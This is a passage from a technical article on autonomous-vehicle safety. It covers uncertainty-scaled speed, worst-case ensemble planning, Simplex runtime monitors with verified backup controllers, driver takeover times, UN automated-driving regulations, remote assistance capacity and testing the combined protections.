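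A slow alarm means the car must drive much more slowly to be able to stop in time. If the car reacts to an obstacle only after the signal has persisted for two more seconds, $t_r$ rises to 2.5 seconds and a 30-metre range allows a speed of only 8.4 m/s (19 miles per hour).

The car also has to slow down before the range shrinks. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s when fog cuts the range from 60 metres to 30, and a stopped lorry appears 30 metres ahead. The car covers 10 metres before it starts braking, brakes over the remaining 20, and hits the lorry at $\sqrt{400-160} \approx 15.5$ m/s, or 35 miles per hour.

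$D$ has to be the distance at which this particular car reliably detects an obstacle, which may be much shorter than the visibility in a weather report. A good way to measure it is noise injection, in which testers add fog of known density to recordings and note how far away the perception system first detects a lorry, a pedestrian or a dark tyre on the road. Where a parked van hides part of the pavement, the relevant range is the distance to the point where someone could step out. If that distance is 15 metres, the car can travel at up to about 9.1 m/s (20 miles per hour). The formula assumes that the obstacle is standing still, so on a single-track road with oncoming traffic, each car has only about half of $D$ in which to stop.

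### Scaling the throttle by entropy

Most uncertainty estimates are not in metres, so engineers have to decide how much to slow the car for a given value. Manchingal and colleagues did this for their driverless racing car, whose network sorts the track ahead into seven shapes. A separate program plans the path from a map of the traffic cones and requests a speed, which the entropy of the network's prediction then scales. The second column below converts the entropy $H$, in bits, to the number of equally likely shapes that would produce it ($2^H$).

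| Entropy | Equally likely shapes | Share of requested speed | Share of braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | Under 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 4.6 to 4.9 | 90% | 81% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 80% | 64% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 5.3 to 6.1 | 60% | 36% |
| 2.6 and above | 6.1 to 7 | Throttle cut | – |

Under these thresholds, the car keeps its full speed until the network's entropy is about that of an even choice between four or five of the seven shapes, then loses all throttle over only another 0.4 bits. When the network misclassified hard right bends as easy left ones, its entropy averaged 2.31 bits, which would reduce the speed by just a fifth.

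On an ordinary lap, the car ran at the requested speed for about 35 seconds, slowed briefly at some of the more complex turns, and nearly stopped a few times in the tighter sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for long stretches and often nearly stopped. The network therefore controls the car's speed in real time. But the published evidence is only speed traces, without lap times or a count of crashes avoided, so we can't tell whether the car slowed in the right places. The near-stops on the ordinary lap would be a serious nuisance on a public road, and possibly a danger to the car behind.

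### Choosing the path whose worst score is best

Slowing down doesn't help a planner that has chosen the wrong path. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces robust imitative planning, which uses disagreement between models to choose the path.

They start with an ensemble of $K$ networks that learn to imitate an expert driver. Given the sensor data $x$ and the car's positions so far, each network predicts the next position as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Multiplying the densities along a whole path $y$ gives $q_k(y \mid x)$, which measures how likely network $k$ considers it that the expert would have driven that way. The planner then looks for

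$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_{k} \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\Big]$$

The first term gives each path its lowest score from any model in the ensemble. The second rewards paths that end near the goal $G$. A less cautious variant replaces the minimum with the average of the log scores.

Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the lane and three networks each score three paths, with the same goal term for every path. The scores are invented, and those closer to zero are better.

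| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Swerve right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −6 | −9 |
| Brake in lane | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Network 1 alone would swerve left, and network 2 alone would swerve right. Averaging the scores selects the left swerve, because two networks' favourable scores outweigh the third's, while the worst-case rule selects braking. Neither rule averages the paths, so neither will steer the car between the two swerves and into the lorry, as averaging steering angles can.

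In practice, the planner starts from a rough path and adjusts it step by step to improve the score. Filos and colleagues also tried having it choose from a fixed library of 64 paths, which was 20 times as fast but noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes.

The CARNOVEL benchmark was built in the CARLA simulator to test the method. All the planners learned from CARLA's autopilot in one simulated town, then drove in places unlike any in their training data. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

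| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The planner in the second row is a useful control. It also uses an ensemble, but judges each plan by the highest score any network gives it, and at roundabouts it did worse than a single network. This suggests that the gain comes from caution, not just from having more networks. The evidence for using the minimum score rather than the average is weaker, since each did better in two of the four settings. The worst-case planner still had fewer infractions per kilometre than the single network in all four.

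There were only five roundabout routes, each repeated ten times, so the improvement from 20 to 42 per cent amounts to about one more completed route out of five. The spread that Filos and colleagues report for the worst-case planner matches it completing two routes in nine repetitions and three in the other. Even so, noise injection can't produce changes in the scene such as roundabouts and hills, so this is evidence that worst-case planning protects against a kind of surprise that perturbed training data leaves out.

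The same ensemble also provides an alarm. Its uncertainty about a path is the variance of the networks' scores:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each model and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that the variance was useful for detecting the coming crash, but the single network's own score was not. However, they tested each model on its own crashes, so they did not compare the two signals on the same scenes.

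In an adaptive variant, an expert supplies a path whenever $u(y^*)$ exceeds a threshold, and the planner follows that path and retrains on it. Success on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which responds instantly and has no lapses in attention. Retraining can make the networks forget what they learned earlier, a problem that Filos and colleagues leave unsolved.

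The worst-case rule can be too cautious, because low scores from one badly trained network can rule out every sensible path. Filos and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the few lowest scores instead. The rule can also miss a danger if all the networks make the same mistake about the lorry, since the path through it then gets a good worst score and a low variance.

### Passing unclear scenes to a generalist

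Another design switches between several driving policies. *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a router network to assign each scene to one of five specialists, for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. A generalist trained on all the data takes over when the router's uncertainty is at least 0.5. This uncertainty is the entropy of the router's probabilities, divided by the maximum for five specialists so that it runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 0.5 when the highest probability falls to about 79 per cent, if the other four specialists share the rest equally.

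On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, GEMINUS had a driving score of 65.39 and completed 37.73 per cent of routes successfully. Without the generalist and the uncertainty rule, it scored 62.38 and completed 32.27 per cent, or about 12 fewer routes. A single policy scored 60.73 and completed 30.91 per cent. Wan and colleagues chose the threshold by trying values from 0 to 1 on the same benchmark, so the gain on new routes may be smaller.

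The router identified the scene correctly in 68 per cent of recorded samples, but in only 2.87 per cent of those that called for giving way. It sent 61.72 per cent of the giving-way samples to the overtaking specialist and only 6.70 per cent to the generalist. Its uncertainty was seldom high on these samples, so the uncertainty rule rarely applied. Wan and colleagues attribute the errors to the small share of such scenes in the training data (3.2 per cent) and to the single front camera, which can't show a vehicle approaching from behind.

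### Switching while recovery is still possible

The generalist in GEMINUS is a neural network that uses the same camera and mostly the same training data as the specialists, so it offers no safety guarantee. The Simplex architecture provides one by using a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to the need to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them without shutting the system down. An advanced controller with no safety guarantee does most of the driving, and a monitor switches between it and the simpler, safe backup.

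The monitor relies on the recoverable region $R$, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the car safe. A state includes the car's position and speed and the distance to obstacles. At each check, the monitor works out every state the car could reach by the next check if the advanced controller did its worst. The advanced controller may continue only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\Delta}(x) \subseteq R$$

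where $x$ now stands for the current state and $\Delta$ for the time between checks. Waiting until the car has left $R$ would be too late, because by then the backup can no longer guarantee a safe outcome.

Suppose the backup can only brake, at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. At 30 miles per hour, it needs 29.2 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could be 1.35 metres closer to the lorry and need 30.0 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at a gap of about 31.3 metres. At 60 metres, it can leave the advanced controller in charge, even if that controller hasn't detected the lorry.

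This proof assumes that the monitor knows where the lorry is. Uncertainty estimation can make the assumption safer by widening the set of possible states. If the distance estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in clear air and 3 metres in fog, a margin of two standard deviations moves the switch to about 32 metres in clear air and 37 in fog. But if perception misses the lorry completely, the monitor has no distance to add a margin to and will treat the lane as empty.

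The backup controller does not need to drive as well as the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex and recommends calculating the reachable states while the system runs. A controller that can only hold its lane and brake may be enough on a quiet road but would be a poor choice in the middle of a junction.

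How often the backup takes over depends largely on how well engineers can describe $R$. If they can prove safety for only a small part of the true region, the monitor will interrupt a lot of harmless driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system for path-following mobile robots that constructs the region for the current conditions as it runs and chooses between several backup controllers. The system remained safe in fault-injection tests.

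*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these checks mostly cover collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres, not whether the car can still finish its trip. A car could avoid every obstacle and still turn into a closed area or run out of charge.

### Learning when to hand over

Some researchers train the switching rule instead of deriving it from a recoverable region. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a system called SAGE, in which an ensemble predicts what will happen next if the car carries out its intended action. They call the resulting risk signal "fear":

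$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the model's uncertainty on a similar scale, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. An expert controller takes over when $F$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ that depends on "curiosity", the difference between the predicted next state and the one that actually followed:

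$$\tau = \tau_{\max} - \rho\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

where $\rho$ is the curiosity relative to its recent average. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\hat{c} = 0.2$ and $\hat{\sigma} = 0.4$, $F$ is 0.3. If the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the car drives on when its predictions have been accurate ($\rho = 0$) and hands over when they have been very poor ($\rho = 1$).

Two details weaken the rule in unfamiliar conditions. Hu and colleagues describe $\hat{\sigma}$ as epistemic uncertainty, but they calculate it by averaging the spreads that the ensemble members predict. In the standard decomposition, this average is the aleatoric uncertainty, and it leaves out disagreement between the members' means. The recent average in $\rho$ may also let the threshold drift back up when unfamiliar conditions persist, as an adaptive alarm threshold does in fog.

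SAGE retrains the driving model on the moments when the expert took over. Hu and colleagues tested it in simulation on traffic scenes from Waymo recordings, altering some so that other vehicles drove more dangerously, for example by cutting in. On 100 test scenes with dangerous traffic, SAGE's collision rate was 13.2 per cent, against 43.8 per cent for a standard reinforcement-learning model and 29.0 per cent for an earlier method with a similar risk signal. SAGE's average speed was only 5 per cent below the standard model's, so slow driving explains little of the difference. The examples after training show the car driving without the expert, so these results probably reflect what the model learned from the takeovers more than how well a takeover protects a car in use.

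In a test where the car moved to an unfamiliar route, the expert also had an advantage that a real backup would lack, because it was a model already trained on that route.

A small wheeled robot then completed all 80 of its runs through four indoor obstacle courses, at less than half a metre per second. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Hu and colleagues warn that the risk signal may be wrong when sensor data is badly corrupted, which would make takeovers late or unnecessary. Testing the signal with injected noise would show how serious this problem is.

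### Switching back without flickering

A single threshold can make two controllers alternate many times a second. Suppose the advanced controller hasn't detected the lorry. The backup brakes for a tenth of a second, which slows the car just enough to pass the monitor's check, so the monitor returns control. The advanced controller then accelerates, and the monitor has to switch again. In theory the car remains safe because the backup always takes over in time, but real brakes may never build up the full pressure that the proof assumes.

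Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem, chattering, in safety filters, which continuously correct the advanced controller's commands instead of replacing the controller.

SAGE keeps the expert in control for a short period after each takeover. Engineers can also make it harder to switch back than to switch over. With SelfOracle's two thresholds, for instance, the backup could take over when the reconstruction error exceeds 0.065 and return control only after the error has stayed below 0.056 for several seconds. The drawback is that the car spends more time on the simpler controller after each false alarm.

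Neither measure is enough if the cause of the switch is still there. An advanced controller that can't detect the lorry will still not detect it five seconds later, so the monitor should also check that the controller's new plan is safe before returning control to it. If that check keeps failing, the backup has to stop the car.

### Faults that both controllers share

A backup controller helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. Suppose each controller fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous moments. If the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. If just 5 per cent of each controller's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail in about 51 in a million.

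*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to such correlated faults and to design errors, both of which are common in learned components. It proposes using different algorithms or sensors. A backup that brakes for any solid group of lidar points in the lane can stop for an overturned lorry without recognising it, so it can work where a camera network fails. Both can fail in dense fog, however, and a backup for those conditions would need radar.

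The same fault can also affect the monitor. If the monitor estimates the distance to the lorry from the same cracked camera as the advanced controller, it may never switch to the backup, even though the backup has good data.

Some designs let the safe and advanced sides of the system communicate. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the advanced one to avoid unnecessary switches. The paper's own design allows more cooperation, at the level of perception. Engineers who do this have to make sure that errors in the learned part can't spread to the part meant to catch them.

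### NVIDIA's paired driving systems

NVIDIA sells a commercial version of this arrangement. Its DRIVE AV software pairs a safety-certified perception and planning system with an end-to-end system that runs Alpamayo, the driving VLA from the earlier noise and confidence tests. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the safety-certified system runs in parallel to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design. In June 2026, NVIDIA also described rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, as guardrails for AI models in robotaxis.

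Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. According to Stellar Moments' *jensen huang ces 2026 keynote*, a second-hand summary of Huang's January 2026 keynote, this evaluator gives control of the car to Alpamayo when confidence is high and to the conventional system when it is low.

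None of these accounts explains how the evaluator measures confidence, what its threshold is, how it switches back or how often it is wrong. The choice of measure matters a great deal because, in tests by Mammen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's confidence in its answers about driving scenes was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator that relied on a similar signal would often leave the wrong system in charge. One that checked each planned path against independent lidar or radar data could work even when Alpamayo was confident but wrong.

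## Handing control to a person or bringing the car to a stop

When neither the main driving system nor a backup controller can safely continue, the car has to hand control to the person inside, stop, or ask a remote worker for help. A handover is the hardest of these to time because a level 3 system allows the driver to look away from the road, so they may be watching a film when the warning comes.

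### A time budget for the handover

The steps of a handover follow one another, so their times add up:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{warn}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The table applies this to a motorway at 30 m/s (67 miles per hour). The times are plausible but invented.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: the monitor's signal rises above its threshold | 0.5 s | 15 m |
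| Decide: the monitor checks that the signal persists | 2 s | 60 m |
| Warn: the warning starts and the driver notices it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Look: the driver looks up and takes the wheel | 2 s | 60 m |
| Act: the driver understands the scene and chooses what to do | 3 s | 90 m |
| Total | 8 s | 240 m |

If the driver then brakes for a stopped lorry at 4 m/s², the car needs another 112.5 metres, so the lorry has to affect the monitor's signal from about 350 metres away. A ten-second warning gives the driver 300 metres, but a two-second warning gives only 60, and hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres even if the driver reacts instantly.

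The failure predictors described earlier give less than ten seconds of warning. SelfOracle's main test measured alarms about four seconds before a failure, or 120 metres at this speed. The tests of ensembles and attention maps used one to three seconds (30 to 90 metres), and Kuhn's monitor for BMW's development cars used seven (210 metres). These times start when the alarm sounds, after the first two steps, and the driver still needs 5.5 seconds for the other three. With SelfOracle, the failure would come before the driver had chosen what to do. Kuhn's monitor would leave 45 metres, and a car braking at 8 m/s² over that distance would still hit the lorry at 30 miles per hour.

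The same alarms are more useful if the car brakes by itself. With four seconds' warning, a half-second brake delay and braking at 5 m/s², it stops in 105 metres, within the 120 available. An alarm that comes too late for a handover can therefore still be early enough for an automatic stop. However, SelfOracle's tests took place at up to 30 miles per hour, so it may not give four seconds' warning on a motorway.

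### How quickly drivers take over

The largest summary of takeover times is *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when the warning included sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so tests with repeated takeovers may underestimate how long a driver would need after months without one.

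A safety margin has to cover drivers who respond much more slowly than average. Suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The mean is then 2.8 seconds, but one driver in 100 takes more than 8 seconds and about three in 1,000 take more than 10. The tail can be longer in practice. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

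Most studies measure takeover time up to the first steering or braking input, which doesn't show whether the driver is driving well. In *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that distraction hardly changed how fast drivers got their hands back on the wheel, but it made the takeover itself worse. Drivers reach for the wheel almost by reflex but need longer to understand the traffic.

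In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured how long drivers in a simulator took to steady their steering after the automation switched off. It took about 35 to 40 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than a kilometre. This is a good reason for the car to keep helping with the steering after the driver has taken the wheel. Requiring a 40-second warning for every handover would be excessive, since the drivers didn't crash during that time.

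More recent evidence is not much more encouraging. Weaver and DeLucia (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments to assess the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Other activities made takeovers worse, especially activities that used the hands or the same senses as driving. There was weak evidence that shorter warnings also made them worse. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference.

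### Showing drivers the system's uncertainty

Information that arrives before the takeover may be more useful. A display of the system's uncertainty could prompt the driver to look up while there is still time to react. Three simulator experiments tested this.

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 drivers travel through snow in a simulated automated car. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took over sooner when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road.

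In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a simple symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger time margin before a collision than the others.

In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues displayed the driving system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while drivers did a visual search task. Drivers looked at the road more when the uncertainty was high, and their takeovers were safer. The display also increased their workload and made them worse at the search task.

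The effect on trust is less clear. Drivers trusted the car less with an uncertainty display in Helldin and colleagues' study and more in Beller and colleagues' study, yet both teams regarded the change as an improvement. Trust matches the system's ability only if it is high where the system drives well and low where it doesn't, so a single average rating before or after a drive can't show whether the two match. The heartbeat experiment is better evidence because the drivers' attention rose and fell with the displayed uncertainty.

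In these experiments, the researchers made the display match the car's difficulties. A real uncertainty estimate may not match them, and drivers would learn to ignore a display based on a signal as weak as Alpamayo 1.5's confidence. If the estimated uncertainty stayed low in front of an overturned lorry, the display would give the driver a reason to keep reading instead of watching the road. Engineers should test the display with the actual estimator, including in scenes where the estimate is wrong.

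### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving on slowly

If no one takes over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The word "minimal" is a little misleading, because the safest state a car with a broken steering motor can reach may still be quite dangerous.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
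| Pull over, then stop | Steering, and sensors that cover the side and rear | The car hits something during the lane change |
| Drive on slowly to a safer place, then stop | Enough sensors for the lower speed | A second fault, or a collision with faster traffic |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, but it can be a poor choice in the conditions that made the car stop. Suppose fog limits visibility to 100 metres on a motorway. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, so they would hit the stopped car at about 35 miles per hour.

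Driving on takes the car out of that danger, but the car then has to rely on damaged sensors for longer. If they reliably detect obstacles only within 20 metres, the earlier speed formula (with a half-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s²) gives a maximum speed of 10.8 m/s, or 24 miles per hour. The car would then take 46 seconds to reach an exit 500 metres ahead, while traffic behind approached at a relative speed of 19 m/s.

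*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* calls for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because no single response suits every fault. The car tries the best one first and falls back to a worse one if it loses more of its abilities on the way. To decide what it can still do, the car can use what HORIBA MIRA (2023) calls a minimum equipment list, which gives the subsystems that must be free of faults for a given mode of driving. A car with a failed side radar might satisfy the list for driving slowly in its lane but not the list for changing lanes.

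An equipment list works only for damage the car has detected. A camera that keeps delivering its last good image appears healthy, so the car would choose a response that depends on it. Testers can use noise injection to check this choice. They apply a perturbation, let the monitor raise its alarm, and record which response the car selects, whether the car can still carry out that response, and where it ends up.

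### The UN lane-keeping rule

UN Regulation No 157 sets numerical requirements for the handover in level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Its first version, from 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

The system starts a handover with a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as sudden heavy rain, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The warning must become stronger within four seconds.

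If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the takeover demand starts before doing this, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Its deceleration should not exceed 4 m/s², except briefly.

At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 metres during the ten-second wait and another 112.5 metres while stopping. It therefore has to keep driving safely for 17.5 seconds after finding that it cannot continue. Testers can check this by holding each perturbation for at least that long and seeing whether the car keeps its lane and avoids other traffic until it stops. A two-second perturbation leaves most of the manoeuvre untested.

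The ten seconds don't apply when a crash is imminent. If a lorry appears 60 metres ahead, the regulation requires the system to make an emergency manoeuvre itself, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. Level 2 drivers don't get ten seconds to take over. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects that drivers must supervise the machine for long periods and then "intervene in a split second when the system fails".

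### The global rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, from motorways to cities (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation No 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No 26, which other countries, such as the United States, can build into their own systems.

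Manufacturers do not have to comply with either text yet. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185, according to the United Nations (2026) notification. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027. Each country has to start its own process for adopting the technical regulation, and may decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

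The new rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could use noise-injection results as part of that evidence, but it has to justify its choice of perturbations and severities.

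**Faults and the edge of the design domain.** According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, the draft technical regulation covers normal, critical and failure situations, and the safe handling of the design domain's boundaries. The UN's 2024 guidelines, on which the regulation builds, are more explicit. Under them, a system should detect faults that compromise its driving, recognise the limits of its domain, anticipate foreseeable exits from it and respond with a fallback.

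A British discussion paper from September, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists collisions, faults, domain exits, remote termination and failed handovers as reasons for a mitigated risk condition. High uncertainty about a scene is not on the list. An overturned lorry on a clear day, for example, could make the system uncertain without being a fault or a domain exit. The general duty to respond to objects and avoid collisions still applies to the lorry, but a manufacturer that wants its uncertainty estimate to trigger a stop has to include that in its own safety concept.

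The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from features that don't. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, the draft requires the first kind to keep checking that the user is "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance objects that both terms are too vague, and adds that driver-monitoring cameras can perform badly in some lighting and when the driver wears glasses. Low sun might therefore degrade the car's view of the road and the driver at once.

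Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have since proposed amendments that would bring the text closer to the takeover research. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they want users to show they are ready by being in a physical position to drive, looking at the relevant parts of the scene and responding appropriately, instead of by touching the steering wheel. The system would reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. If there was too little time for a handover, it would go straight to a mitigated risk condition. These changes are sensible, since a sleepy driver can hold a wheel, but they were still proposals in October 2026.

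The rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or exactly where. Under draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder, somewhere beyond the next exit and the nearest parking spot. Driving on slowly is therefore a way to reach the condition but doesn't satisfy it. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a May proposal to amend the technical regulation, sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² for two fallback entries, the same as in Regulation 157.

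China has gone further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and requires level 3 systems to be able to change lanes as part of stopping when the user does not respond.

Manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences promptly, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report wider trends periodically. They must also report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to interpret that requirement, points out that the regulation does not require a report when the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. For example, a manufacturer would not have to report that a car stopped just beyond the crest of a hill unless something else made the event reportable.

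In July, the group drafting the guidance removed its provisions on choosing where to stop and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision. Until it settles that question, the reports will be poor evidence of whether fallbacks work. Consumer Reports asks US regulators to record not only crashes but also miles driven and whether the system had left its domain, asked for a takeover, started a fallback or used remote help. With those figures, analysts could calculate how often each step fails.

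The recordings may be too short for the same purpose. The May proposal specifies images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event. If a crash comes at the end of a ten-second handover, the images won't cover the first three seconds, including the start of the warning.

### What remote workers can do

A driverless car can send a request for help over a mobile network. A British paper from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support. In remote termination, a worker disables the automated feature until someone allows it again. In fleet management, the worker only observes. In remote assistance, the worker provides information, such as which way to pass a blocked lane, but the car still does the driving. The worker steers and brakes only in remote driving.

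Remote driving is very sensitive to delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the car travels 4 metres at 30 miles per hour, or 9 metres at 67 miles per hour, before it can respond to anything the driver sees. The driver's reaction time adds to this distance.

With remote assistance, a short network delay matters less because the car avoids obstacles by itself. The longer delay comes from the worker, who has to answer the call, look at several camera views and understand a scene without having seen what led up to it. If that takes 20 seconds, a car at 30 m/s would travel 600 metres. Remote assistance is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and the car has to stop, or at least be able to continue safely, before it asks for help. The worker can then help a stopped car get moving again.

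The remote worker sees the road through the car's sensors, so mud on the lens blocks the worker's view too, and a frozen camera can show an empty lane to both the worker and the driving software. Testers should include the remote worker in some noise-injection runs and count how often the worker approves an unsafe path.

### When many cars call at once

A remote centre is economical because few cars need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each call once every two hours, and a call takes one minute. That makes 500 calls an hour and keeps 8.3 workers busy on average. If 12 are on duty and the calls arrive independently, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 3 seconds.

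False alarms can overwhelm this arrangement even on an ordinary day. At SelfOracle's stricter threshold, each car would raise about 2.4 false alarms an hour. If every alarm led to a one-minute call, the fleet would keep 40 workers busy. At the looser threshold, each car would raise 55 an hour, and the fleet would need more than 900 workers. The car therefore has to handle most alarms alone, for example by slowing down.

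The calculation also fails when one event affects many cars. If a power cut turns off a district's traffic lights and 300 cars call together, the 12 workers need 25 minutes to answer them all, and the average wait is 12 minutes even if no more cars call. Waymo had this kind of surge in San Francisco in December 2025. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single cause defeats protections that looked independent. Fog, a faulty software update or a map error could have the same effect. A mobile network failure is worse, since it can stop the cars from calling.

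Waiting cars can add to the problem by blocking one another and the roads that emergency vehicles need. Doubling the staff to 24 would still leave an average wait of almost 6 minutes. It helps more to give each car a safe response that doesn't require a remote answer, such as treating a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, and to answer calls from cars in live lanes first. The British paper suggests that future rules could cover how the system must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Operators can test this now by applying the same perturbation to hundreds of simulated cars at once, then cutting their remote connection.

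## Testing the whole system on surprises it was not built for

Noise training, an uncertainty monitor and a fallback can each do well in their own tests and still fail when combined. The monitor may raise the alarm too late for the fallback to work, or the fallback may leave the car stuck in a more dangerous place. To find such failures, testers have to run the complete system in closed loop, in unexpected situations that nobody used while building it.

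### Four versions of the same car

The basic experiment compares four versions of the driving system: one with neither protection, one with noise training, one with the monitor and its fallback, and one with everything. All four drive the same routes with the same random seeds, as the models did in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026). Write $C$ for the number of crashes. The first subscript is 1 if the model had noise training, and the second is 1 if the monitor and fallback are active. If each protection removes the same share of crashes with or without the other, then

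$$C_{11} = \frac{C_{10}\,C_{01}}{C_{00}}$$

In an invented example, 1,000 hazards cause 100 crashes in the plain system, 60 with noise training alone, and 40 with the monitor and fallback alone. The formula predicts 24 crashes for the full system. If testers count 36, either the two protections largely prevent the same crashes or the noise training has made the monitor worse. Testers who compared only the plain and full systems would see a 64 per cent cut in crashes and miss that adding noise training to the monitor and fallback prevented only four crashes, from 40 to 36.

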